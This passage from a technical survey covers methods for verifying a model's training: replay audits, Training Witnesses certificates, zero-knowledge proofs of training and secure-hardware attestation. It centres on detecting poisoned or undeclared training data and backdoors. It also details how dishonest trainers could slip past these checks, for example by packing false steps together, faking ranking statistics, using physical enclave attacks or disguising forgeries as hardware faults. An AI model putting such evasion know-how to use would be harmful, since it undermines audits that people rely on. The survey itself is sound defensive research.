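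For a row of four weights, the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the plain sum of the weights, and (1, 2, 3, 4) gives a weighted sum. Changing one weight changes the plain sum. Changing two can leave the plain sum the same if one goes up by as much as the other goes down, but then the weighted sum changes, because the two weights have different multipliers. Keeping both sums the same requires changing at least three weights, for example by adding 0.1 to the first, subtracting 0.2 from the second and adding 0.1 to the third. In general, with l random directions, an undetected change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in the row.

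The directions are visible in the certificate, so a trainer could look for changes that cancel out. As a second defense, whenever the program replays a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly. An invisible change has to touch many weights, which makes it easier for this comparison to hit one. Liu and Sharma prove that a false change to the weights goes undetected with probability at most about

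1 − p · G/N

where p is the share of steps replayed, N is the number of weights in the model, and G is the smallest number of weights that an invisible change could alter.

This guarantees almost no chance of catching a small edit. Suppose the model has 100 million weights, in rows of 1,000, and the fingerprint uses 100 directions. An edit to one row must alter at least 101 weights to be invisible to the fingerprint. If it alters only 101, the random comparison would hit one of them about once in a million tries, and the comparison takes place in only 1 percent of steps. The guaranteed chance of detection is therefore about one in 100 million.

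This gap matters for direct edits to the weights. Ordinary training on undeclared data also changes the optimizer's running averages, which the replay compares in full, so the replay exposes any such step that it samples. Between steps, the program only has to confirm that the optimizer state hasn't changed, which it does with several rounds of hashing that use fresh secret multipliers. Two different states match in any one round with probability at most one half, so 40 rounds would miss a change less than once in a trillion times.

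Liu and Sharma also tested whether edits could usefully change a model without being detected. They adjusted a model with 100 million weights to change its output on chosen passages while trying to keep its fingerprint and its output on training text the same. The fingerprint detected every altered model they plotted. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the evidence for floating-point arithmetic is experimental.

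### What it costs and what it catches

The experiments used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which ran on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, writing the certificate increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These measurements covered 100 million tokens of training, not a complete run. The overhead was low partly because the program can do its copying while the GPUs exchange data with each other. The certificate gets longer as training goes on, but a verifier can read it on a single processor core without storing it all.

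Liu and Sharma then replaced, added or removed training sequences and checked 1 percent of the steps. The detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was nearly certain at the amounts earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes many steps false. The same changes packed into fewer steps would be harder to catch.

Choi and colleagues' memorization tests did worse in the comparison, especially on added data, but in their full protocol the verifier also replays some segments.

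### The program on the trainer's machine

The weakest assumption in Training Witnesses is that the trainer can't tamper with the program that writes the certificate. The program runs on a machine where the trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage. Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscation, scrambling its code in a way that still lets the trainer run it. They assume that the trainer then can't copy the program's secret keys, imitate it or change it. If that assumption fails, a trainer could sign clean records for steps that never took place. Raising the check rate wouldn't help, because the same program carries out the checks and reports the results.

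Some of the checking code also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code. The program looks for signs that someone has altered its functions, but Liu and Sharma describe this as a best-effort defense. They haven't commissioned a full security audit, but they asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate that would pass, and it failed after eight hours. An attempt by a company's skilled engineers over several months would be a much stronger test.

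The slower alternative is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. Using it instead of the obfuscated program would mean the verifier no longer has to assume that the trainer can't unscramble the code. Liu and Sharma use this version in their security proof but give no timings for it, so the figure of 1.19 applies only to the obfuscated version. They describe the functions that such proofs would replace as light, unlike proofs for whole training steps. A trainer could also run the program on trusted chips.

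Ruling out poisoned data also requires assuming that the training code contains none and that the starting weights have no backdoor. The trainer can keep the code for a training step private and publish only its hash. Code can contain data, so the program measures the code's size to stop a trainer from hiding a dataset there. But a poisoned page takes up only a few kilobytes, so a size limit might not exclude it. The certificate also covers only training from the starting weights onward. If training began from an existing model, a backdoor could already have been there.

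### ReplayAudit: sealing the whole run first

In ReplayAudit, the verifier repeats the sampled steps itself, so it doesn't have to trust a program on the trainer's machine. Xia and colleagues designed it for a client who supplies a dataset and pays someone else to fine-tune a model on it. The trainer uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. This keeps checkpoints small, at about 61 megabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

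The full design has five stages:

1. **Agree.** The client and the trainer fix the original model, the settings, the Merkle root of the dataset, and the rule for choosing which steps to check.
2. **Train.** The trainer publishes a hash of each step's record, which covers the batch, the state before and after, the loss and the size of the update. It saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
3. **Seal.** The trainer publishes a hash that covers the whole run, and the verifier acknowledges it.
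4. **Draw.** The verifier takes the next number from drand, a public source of random numbers, and combines it with the sealed hash to choose the steps.
5. **Replay.** For each chosen step, the verifier loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and trains forward. Every result must match the record bit for bit.

If the trainer saves a checkpoint every five steps and the draw picks step 13, the verifier starts from checkpoint 10 and repeats steps 11, 12 and 13. Repeating the steps in between can make the verifier much more likely to check a false step. A random draw of 10 from 200 steps has about a 23 percent chance of picking at least one of five false steps, but in one calculation with five skipped updates, the replayed stretches included at least one of them 55 percent of the time.

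Xia and colleagues also calculate how large a penalty would deter a trainer who cares only about money. If the only chance of being caught is that the draw picks a false step, the trainer's loss when caught must be more than 19 times the gain from cheating if one step is false, 3.4 times if five are, and 1.45 times if ten are.

Exact replay requires the same type of GPU and the same software. It also requires deterministic GPU operations, which made training a 7-billion-weight model 13 to 50 percent slower, depending on the length of the training texts. Writing the records added less than 1 percent. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

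### Spending more checks on unusual steps

Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the number of checks by looking first at steps with an unusual loss or update size. They rank all the steps, spend about 80 percent of the checks on the top 15 percent, and draw the rest from all the remaining steps. They tested this on a 100-step run with a 1.5-billion-weight model, using enough checks for at least a 90 percent chance of drawing a false step:

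| What the trainer did wrong | Checks, uniform draw | Checks, ranked draw | Median time, uniform | Median time, ranked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled the learning rate in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Quadrupled the learning rate in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| Skipped 5 updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

The ranking helped with the learning rate because it put about half of the false steps in the top 15 percent. It put none of the skipped updates there, so most of the checks went to the wrong steps.

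The savings are probably overstated. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing where the false steps were, which a real verifier wouldn't know, and they timed all the audits on the same honest run. The trainer also supplies the numbers used for the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reports for the false steps in a 200-step run with more ordinary values, the ranked draw needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for the uniform draw. In simulations, they assumed that poisoned batches would stand out, but they didn't measure any real ones.

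### Poison that the trainer declared

As a negative control, Xia and colleagues simulated a trainer who put harmful data in the dataset before committing to it and then trained exactly as declared. As expected, the audit detected none of these cases, because every step was computed from the declared data. In the same simulations, the audit detected undeclared data at close to the predicted rates. A sealed record can therefore show that a trainer kept to its dataset, but someone still has to search the dataset for the flagged source.

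The prototype leaves out two parts of the design. It generates its own random numbers after sealing instead of using the public source, so outsiders would have to trust whoever ran the draw. It also checks the hash of each batch but doesn't prove that the batch came from the committed dataset. In a 100-step test on a model with 7 billion weights, with three planted faults, the verifier drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. For that step, the trainer had reported an update of size zero, but the replay gave about 0.085. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. A separate 20-step test on a tiny model used a public random number from drand and caught a fabricated step.

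The verifier receives the checkpoints and batches it needs for the replay. This is no problem if the verifier is a client who supplied the data, but a company may not want to show this material to an outsider.

### OVIG: longer stretches and a tolerance

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, lets the verifier use a different type of GPU from the trainer's. Before the job starts, someone runs a short stretch of the same training on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. Su and colleagues used ten types and set the limits on acceptable differences at three times the largest they measured. After training, the trainer commits its checkpoints, and a later random number selects the stretches to check. A committee replays each selected stretch, computes the gradient at its own endpoint and at the trainer's, and compares the differences with the limits.

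Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the trainer's storage by a factor of about 1,996. Checking added 14.3 percent to the total computation. None of the attacks Su and colleagues tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limits. The system depends on honest measurements at the start and an honest majority on the committee. Trainers put down a deposit, which they lose if they fail a check.

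OVIG can detect a deviation only if it pushes the gradient differences past the limits. It compares gradients only at the end of each stretch, and a few poisoned documents somewhere in 2,000 steps may not leave a difference that large.

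## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier who replays training steps has to see the data in them. Training Witnesses keeps the data private, but the verifier has to trust a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the verifier check the training without seeing the data or trusting such a program. The trainer publishes commitments to the dataset and the final weights, along with a proof that running a declared training algorithm on that dataset produces those weights. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the data or the weights. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formulated this goal and the guarantees such a proof should give.

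A complete proof would show that every example in every training step came from the committed dataset. It would therefore rule out even one undeclared document, which random checks would usually miss. If training began from random weights, this would establish the exhaustiveness claim for the committed model.

The training algorithm usually stays public. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof or the verifier's program essentially contains the algorithm, which is a drawback for companies that treat their training methods as trade secrets.

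### One training step as equations

Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers, so proving a training step requires first rewriting it in that form. The numbers belong to a finite field, which means they wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. Sums in the field are exact, and the order of addition doesn't matter.

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as wx. Suppose w = 3, the training example is x = 2 and y = 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. The prediction is 6, which is 2 too high. The gradient is 2 × 2 = 4, and the new weight is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. To avoid fractions, the trainer stores the weight in tenths, as W = 30 before the step and W′ = 26 after it. The step then becomes four equations:

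- P = W · x (60 = 30 · 2)
- E = P − 10 · y (20 = 60 − 40)
- G = E · x (40 = 20 · 2)
- 10 · W′ = 10 · W − G (260 = 300 − 40)

If G weren't a multiple of 10, the trainer would have to round, and another condition would keep the remainder between 0 and 9.

The verifier sees none of these numbers. It has commitments to the data and the weights, and a proof that the trainer knows values satisfying every equation. Cryptographers call these private values the witness. In a real training step, the witness includes every intermediate result and gradient, so it is much larger than the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory for one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights. The computation fits on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory only because the program handles one layer at a time.

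### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, both when the model makes predictions and when the program computes the gradients. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check the result without repeating them.

Each entry in the result is a sum of products. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 2, 2) item by item and adding the results gives 17. Number the four positions in binary, as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits u and v. Two formulas then reproduce the lists:

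a(u, v) = 1 + 2u + v and b(u, v) = 1 + u

At position 11, for example, the formulas give 4 and 2. They also have values at points outside the lists, such as u = 5 and v = 3, and the protocol uses these points to expose false claims.

1. The trainer adds up a · b for v = 0 and v = 1 while leaving u open, and sends the result, s(u) = 3 + 7u + 4u². The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 14 = 17.
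2. The verifier picks a random value for u, say 5, and calculates s(5) = 138. The trainer now has to show that, with u = 5, the two remaining products add up to 138.
3. The trainer sends t(v) = 66 + 6v. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 66 + 72 = 138.
4. The verifier picks a random value for v, say 3, and calculates t(3) = 84. It then checks that a(5, 3) · b(5, 3) = 14 · 6 = 84.

A trainer who claimed 18 would have to send a false s(u), because the true one adds up to 17. The false and true formulas are both quadratic, so they agree at no more than two points. If the prime is about 2³¹, the chance that the verifier's random u is one of those points is less than one in a billion. If it isn't, the trainer has to send a false t(v) as well, and the last check almost certainly fails.

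A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of remaining terms. To check the whole matrix at once, the verifier treats the result as a formula too and tests it at a random point, since a single wrong entry changes the formula at almost every point. The trainer's work on the proof is roughly proportional to the size of the matrices, which have about 17 million entries each.

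The verifier never sees the matrices, but needs the value of each formula at one random point for the last check. The trainer supplies these values with a short proof that they match the commitments. Cryptographers call this opening the commitment. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages can replace the verifier's random choices, so anyone can check the proof later. The trainer also adds random numbers to hide the private values.

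### Nonlinear functions and many steps

Neural networks also use functions that additions and multiplications express poorly. One of the simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For these, the trainer and the verifier agree on a table of every permitted input with its correct output, and the trainer proves that each pair it used is in the table. One method turns each pair into a single number with the help of a random multiplier, then checks at a random point α that

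Σᵢ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ)

Here the f's are the pairs the trainer used, the t's are the table entries, and mⱼ is the number of times the trainer used entry j. A false pair such as (−1, 5) adds a term on the left that no term on the right can match. A table for a function of 16-bit numbers has 65,536 entries. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a specialized proof for ReLU that also covers ReLU's part in calculating the gradients.

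A training run has thousands of steps, and a verifier doesn't want to check thousands of proofs. Folding combines them. Take an equation that should equal zero, such as W′ − W + ηG = 0, and let e₁ and e₂ be the values of its left side in two different steps. Given a random number r, the trainer proves only that

e₁ + r · e₂ = 0

If either step is wrong, the error goes undetected for at most one value of r. Equations that multiply private values need an extra term, because the product (a₁ + r·a₂)(b₁ + r·b₂) contains r(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁), which belongs to neither step. The trainer has to commit to this term before learning r. The proof also has to show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

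Repeated folding reduces the whole training run to one short proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The trainer still has to do the cryptographic work for every training step.

### What proving a step costs

Garg and colleagues observed that general-purpose proof systems could already prove training in theory, but would take impractically long. The first practical protocols handled only small models such as logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Two early systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, saved work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the training. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves successive training steps for deeper networks. It takes about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues,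 2026). *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving a complete VGG-11 run of 150 epochs would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years.

For large language models, the proofs cover LoRA fine-tuning. Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, the trainer can commit to them once and reuse the commitment.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | Verification | Proof size |
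|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 image classifier | about 15 minutes | – | – |
| VeriLoRA, developers' figures | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 s | – | – |
| VeriLoRA, run by Xia and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 253 s | 39.7 s | – |
| VeriLoRA, run by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 327 s | 46.9 s | – |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA, model size not given | 16.8–31.2 s | under 0.2 s for the whole run | 4–6 MB for the whole run |

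VeriLoRA is a working prover, and Xia and colleagues ran its public code on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The figures in the table are for texts of 2,048 tokens. The test wasn't fully independent, since Taotao Wang co-wrote both their paper and VeriLoRA's. At about four minutes per step, proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model would take one GPU about 70 hours. VeriLoRA's developers put the slowdown at about a thousand times. Shorter texts take less time, but not proportionally less, because opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048.

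Verifiable Fine-Tuning looks about ten times faster, but its developers reported the figures themselves. Xia and colleagues list these figures without a model size and didn't test the system because they wanted provers with public code.

Running code can also reveal gaps that a paper's security argument doesn't. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM, a system that proves a model's outputs rather than its training. They found that the code didn't tie the weight values to the statement it proved, so a proof still passed when only the weights were changed. The same gap would make a proof of training useless, because such a proof has to show that those specific weights came from the training.

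Both fine-tuning systems approximate the usual floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. Akgül and colleagues report that this raised their models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. A trainer who fine-tunes in floating point and then proves a whole-number version of the same run will get two slightly different sets of weights, and the proof covers only the whole-number set. Even a perfect proof of fine-tuning would not reveal poisoned documents in the original model's training data.

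### A plan for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that these costs come from trying to prove everything in whole-number arithmetic. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a large training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They estimate that their design would have an overhead of 2 to 10 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. The paper doesn't present a working prover, but they think a usable prototype could be ready in about three years.

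The savings in computation come mainly from sampling. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The verifier then picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer proves one step on them to show that its machines follow that procedure. During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The verifier's device on the cables between the machines also hashes the traffic, so that the trainer can't invent a run.

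Once the trainer can no longer change these records, the verifier chooses which part of the computation to check. The trainer repeats that part on its own GPUs and proves that the results match the hashes. This is much like ReplayAudit, except that the trainer supplies a proof instead of handing over the data. The proof reproduces the rounding of the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, so the trainer doesn't have to train in whole numbers. The verifier never learns the model's architecture.

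Sampling also takes place within each matrix product. The verifier chooses 4,605 entries of the result at random, and the trainer proves that each one is correct. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99^4605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If only one entry in 100,000 is wrong, the same sample finds an error less than 5 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no hard theorem for such small deviations. By their figures for the number of equations and the speed of proving, checking every entry in one training step would take 1,024 GPUs about 174 years. With sampling, it takes about seven hours and costs about $14,000.

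For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, at up to $12 each, and only ten checks of complete steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million training budget. Most of the 2 to 10 percent overhead comes from making the GPUs produce the same bits every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 percent, depending on the length of the texts, but on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs. The cost of hashing and the speed of proving are estimates.

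#### Finding undeclared data

The design can detect undeclared data by tracing the inputs of randomly chosen steps back to the committed dataset. If the trainer used α times as much data as it declared, Q such checks find some of the excess with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

To have a 99 percent chance of catching undeclared data, the verifier needs two checks if the trainer used ten times the declared data, seven if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10 percent more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this calculation for a trainer who exceeds a legal limit on computing. Adding a hundred poisoned pages of 500 tokens each to the 8.8-billion-token run described earlier would make α only about 1.0000057, and the verifier would need about 810,000 checks for a 99 percent chance of finding one.

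If a training step included a poisoned page, most of the other checks would still pass, because the trainer would have done the arithmetic on that page correctly. The page would fail only a check that compared the input with the dataset.

The trainer can also promise in advance that no more than a certain share of its data will fail a public filter. The proof then applies the filter to a random sample of the dataset. That could show that poisoned pages are rare, but not that there are none.

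#### What could stop it from working

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet proved the gradient calculation in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with only a million weights. If there were a fundamental obstacle to doing so, they would have to redesign the protocol. The network device also needs a reliable way to match the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the model, and it can't see traffic between GPUs in the same machine.

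The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts models.

Hardware faults are another difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that in a run of this size, a chip will change a number without anyone noticing roughly 100 to 1,000 times. An honest trainer would fail a check that landed on one of these errors. If the verifier excused such failures, a dishonest trainer could disguise false steps as faults.

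One of the three later applied for a grant to continue the work. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), the applicant writes that the most likely failure is finding only secure protocols that need too much computation, or efficient ones that are open to attack. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design with similar records and random checks, but the preferred check is to repeat the computation in an isolated facility. Zero-knowledge proofs are a tentative second choice, in case they mature.

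### Proofs that allow for rounding

Sumcheck would greatly reduce the computation needed for the large-model design, but it requires exact arithmetic. One solution would be to train in integers. OPEN-1B used 8-bit integers for most of its large matrix multiplications, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained entirely in integers. The other solution is to use a proof that tolerates rounding.

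Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, describe a protocol in which both the trainer and the verifier round their numbers. Let C(x) be the exact result of a computation and y the result that the trainer claims. The protocol sets two limits, Δ₀ and a larger one, Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest trainer if

|y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀

and almost always rejects any trainer if the difference is greater than Δ. Between the two limits, the protocol guarantees nothing.

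In ordinary sumcheck, a false formula agrees with the true one at only a few points. If the verifier also accepts near matches, a false formula may pass at many more points, and a cheating trainer can make its error a little smaller in every round. Bitan and colleagues found a way to control this for a single sum. Das and colleagues extend it to computations with many layers. They start from the last check and work backward, choosing the tolerance at each round so that a large error in the result can't shrink to nothing over the rounds.

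The precision that Das and colleagues' theorem requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with several operations, so the 16-bit arithmetic used to train such a model may be far too coarse. However, the theorem shows only that this much precision is sufficient, and less might be enough. Their work is theoretical and doesn't include a working prover.

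Approximate proofs would also bring back the tolerance for error that exact proofs avoid. The result covers a single computation, while a training run has thousands of steps. A trainer allowed a small error at each step might be able to produce a forgery, as with replay on ordinary hardware.

### Proofs that sound similar

In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the verifier then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Despite the method's name, this doesn't prove training, because the proof leaves out the gradients and weight updates. The computation it needs therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training run. Liang and colleagues report times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. They timed the model's main operations separately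 rather than timing one complete proof.

This could still help with the poisoned documents. A verifier could ask for the model's loss on each one, and an unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorized it. The company could keep its weights private, and it couldn't swap in a cleaner model after seeing the texts. The proof guarantees only that the loss is correct, so the verifier would still have to judge statistically whether that loss means the trainer used the document.

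*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) presents a method meant to show that an answer came from a model trained on approved data, such as a hospital's own records. The proof ties together the answer, a commitment to the model's weights, and signed information about the dataset. Namazi and colleagues describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its present state without exposure to the claimed data. By design, the method does not prove the training steps.

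That is an inclusion claim, so it would also be true of a model trained on the hospital's records and a hundred poisoned pages. Namazi and colleagues sometimes make the stronger claim that the model drew only on authorized data, but showing that would require accounting for all of the training data.

Other proofs check the final model. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) base their proof on showing that this model is close to an optimum. In their later paper on directional sharpness, the trainer proves how the model's error on the training data responds to a series of small changes in the weights. For VGG-11, this took about 89 minutes instead of the estimated 118,671 hours. In their experiments, the measure flagged models with backdoors even when ordinary accuracy tests did not. It may therefore help detect poisoning, but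 a model could pass even if the trainer did not keep to its declared data.

### Where the committed data came from

A complete proof of every training step still takes as given whatever dataset the trainer committed to. If the trainer commits to a collection that contains the poisoned documents and trains on it as declared, the proof is valid. Because the data is private, this is harder to notice than in OPEN-1B, where anyone can search the files. A trainer can also choose data that imitates the effect of a flagged source and then produce a valid proof of training on that data.

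In their work on sharpness, Tan and colleagues assume that the dataset has been authenticated, and they exclude forged datasets from their threat model. They say that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. The authentication could come from a trusted supplier who signs the data, or from further proofs about its contents.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning adds a signed-off manifest that records where the data came from, its licenses, and how much the trainer may take from each source. The proof can enforce those limits, but it doesn't show whether the sources are labeled correctly. ZkAudit lets an auditor request further calculations on the committed data, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes. A verifier with a list of poisoned documents could use one to check whether the dataset contains any of them without seeing the rest of the data, but the check would miss poisoned documents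 that nobody has identified.

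## Checking without publishing the data: secure hardware, inspection and disclosure law

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the training data private, but producing one can take about a thousand times as long as the training. Secure hardware can link a dataset to a model with far less computation, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip, because the evidence is the chip's signature rather than a mathematical proof.

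### Attestation, step by step

Some processors can set aside a region of memory, called an enclave, that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. Even the operating system has no access. The processor can also sign a statement about which program ran there. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used both features to certify training:

1. The trainer loads the training program into an enclave, and the processor hashes the program. This hash is the measurement.
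2. The program copies the dataset into the enclave and hashes it along the way. The trainer therefore can't have one file hashed and train on another.
3. The program trains the model inside the enclave.
4. It hashes the finished weights and puts the results in a report, together with the hashes of the dataset and the model's architecture.
5. The processor adds the measurement and signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
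6. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of a program it has inspected, and compares the hash of the weights with the released model.

The signed report means this program turned the dataset with hash D into the weights with hash W. It covers every training step, so it rules out even one undeclared document, provided the program had no other source of data. The software that Duddu and colleagues used to run ordinary Python code in an enclave checks some permitted files against a recorded hash but lets the program read others without a check. A trainer could hide poisoned documents in an unchecked file. The list of permitted files is part of the measurement, so the verifier can inspect it along with the code to make sure the program hashes everything it trains on.

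Duddu and colleagues also use enclaves to measure properties of a private dataset, such as the ratio of men to women in census records, and to sign the result together with the dataset's hash. They write that this works for any property that Python code can compute. A script could therefore search the dataset for a list of poisoned documents, though they didn't test this. One signed report would show that the dataset with hash D contains none of the documents, and another would show that the weights came from training on that dataset. If training began from random weights, the two reports would show that the model wasn't trained on those documents, without revealing any of the data.

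Hashing and signing added at most 0.32 percent to the time needed to train in an enclave on an ordinary processor, which is already slow. A film-review classifier with about 2 million weights took almost two and a half days to train on 37,500 reviews, and the largest model tested had only 14.7 million weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training an image model called ViT-Large entirely inside an enclave took 31 times as long as ordinary training, and larger language models didn't fit in the enclave.

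### Training on protected GPUs

Recent NVIDIA GPUs can extend the protected area beyond the main processor. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the system encrypts all data moving between the processor and the GPUs or between GPUs. The processor and the GPU each sign statements about their state, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after those statements pass a check.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. They trained the same models on the same hardware with the protection on and off:

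| Model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

All of the extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. The arithmetic was as fast as before.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated a much larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Protected training on four GPUs would take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. NVIDIA hadn't yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated it with their own encryption software.

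In their analysis, the overhead can grow so quickly because each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt data and check that nobody has altered it whenever the GPUs combine their gradients. With n GPUs, this takes 4 × (n − 1) operations each time. GPT-2-XL combines gradients 142 times in each training step, so four GPUs need 4 × 3 × 142, or 1,704 operations per step. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger packets reduced the slowdown to about three times.

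Asad and Grunseid's figures are probably a better guide to current overhead because they come from real protected hardware. However, both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and tested only one machine. The largest training runs use many machines, and the protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so the data has to take a slower, encrypted route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time that adds, and their figures also exclude attestation. Unlike *Laminator*, neither study produced a signed link between a dataset and a model's weights.

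### Using the enclave only for spot checks

Jin and colleagues' own system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave only to check the work afterward. It is meant for a client who supplies data to a company for fine-tuning but never receives the weights. Without a check, the client cannot tell whether the company used the data as agreed.

An enclave is too small to hold a large model, so AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks. One block might cover four layers over eight training steps. During training, the company hashes the values and gradients that pass between blocks, as well as the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each block. It sends these hashes to the client, who picks some blocks at random after training. An enclave on the company's premises confirms that the stored values match the hashes, repeats the calculation for those blocks, and checks that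 the results agree within a small tolerance. Neighboring blocks share the values at their boundary, so the company can't combine blocks from unrelated runs. The client learns only whether the blocks passed.

Recording the blocks lengthened training by 18 to 36 percent for a language model with 8 billion weights and by 11 to 28 percent for one with 14 billion. Larger blocks slowed training less but took longer to check. Each check took 21 to 122 seconds in the enclave, and the records used 131 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples.

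AFTUNE needs no tolerance to detect a changed training example, because the client has already hashed its own data and any change gives a different hash. The client can therefore concentrate on checking the blocks that take in data. Jin and colleagues calculate the odds for an earlier poisoning experiment with 1,401 poisoned examples, which would fall in at least 22 such blocks. Checking a random tenth of the blocks that take in data would find at least one poisoned block about 90 percent of the time. If all the poisoned examples were in a single block, the same check would miss them 90 percent of the time.

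A developer that trains on its own data has no client to supply those hashes, so it would have to commit to its dataset before training.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

The chip's manufacturer certifies the keys that sign the reports. Anyone who obtained one could sign a report of a training run that never took place. Duddu and colleagues point out that an enclave's reports can still be trusted if it leaks training data, but not if it leaks its signing key. A signature shows only which code ran, so the verifier also needs someone to vouch that the training program is sound. In *Laminator*, the verifier accepts reports only from a list of approved programs.

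It also matters who has physical custody of the chips. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to servers have broken the protections of recent Intel and AMD processors, which let them break the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs as well. The companies' notices about the attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both classify physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD plans no fix.

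This is a serious weakness when the trainer owns the data center, because the party making the claim has all the physical access it wants. Running the Training Witnesses program on secure chips would have the same weakness if the trainer had possession of the chips. Attestation is more convincing if the chips are in a building that the trainer doesn't control, or that both sides guard.

### Chip logs and inspections

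Shavit's 2023 plan combines secure hardware with inspections. Each AI chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. The trainer would keep a transcript of every large training run. Months later, inspectors would choose a random sample of chips and read their logs.

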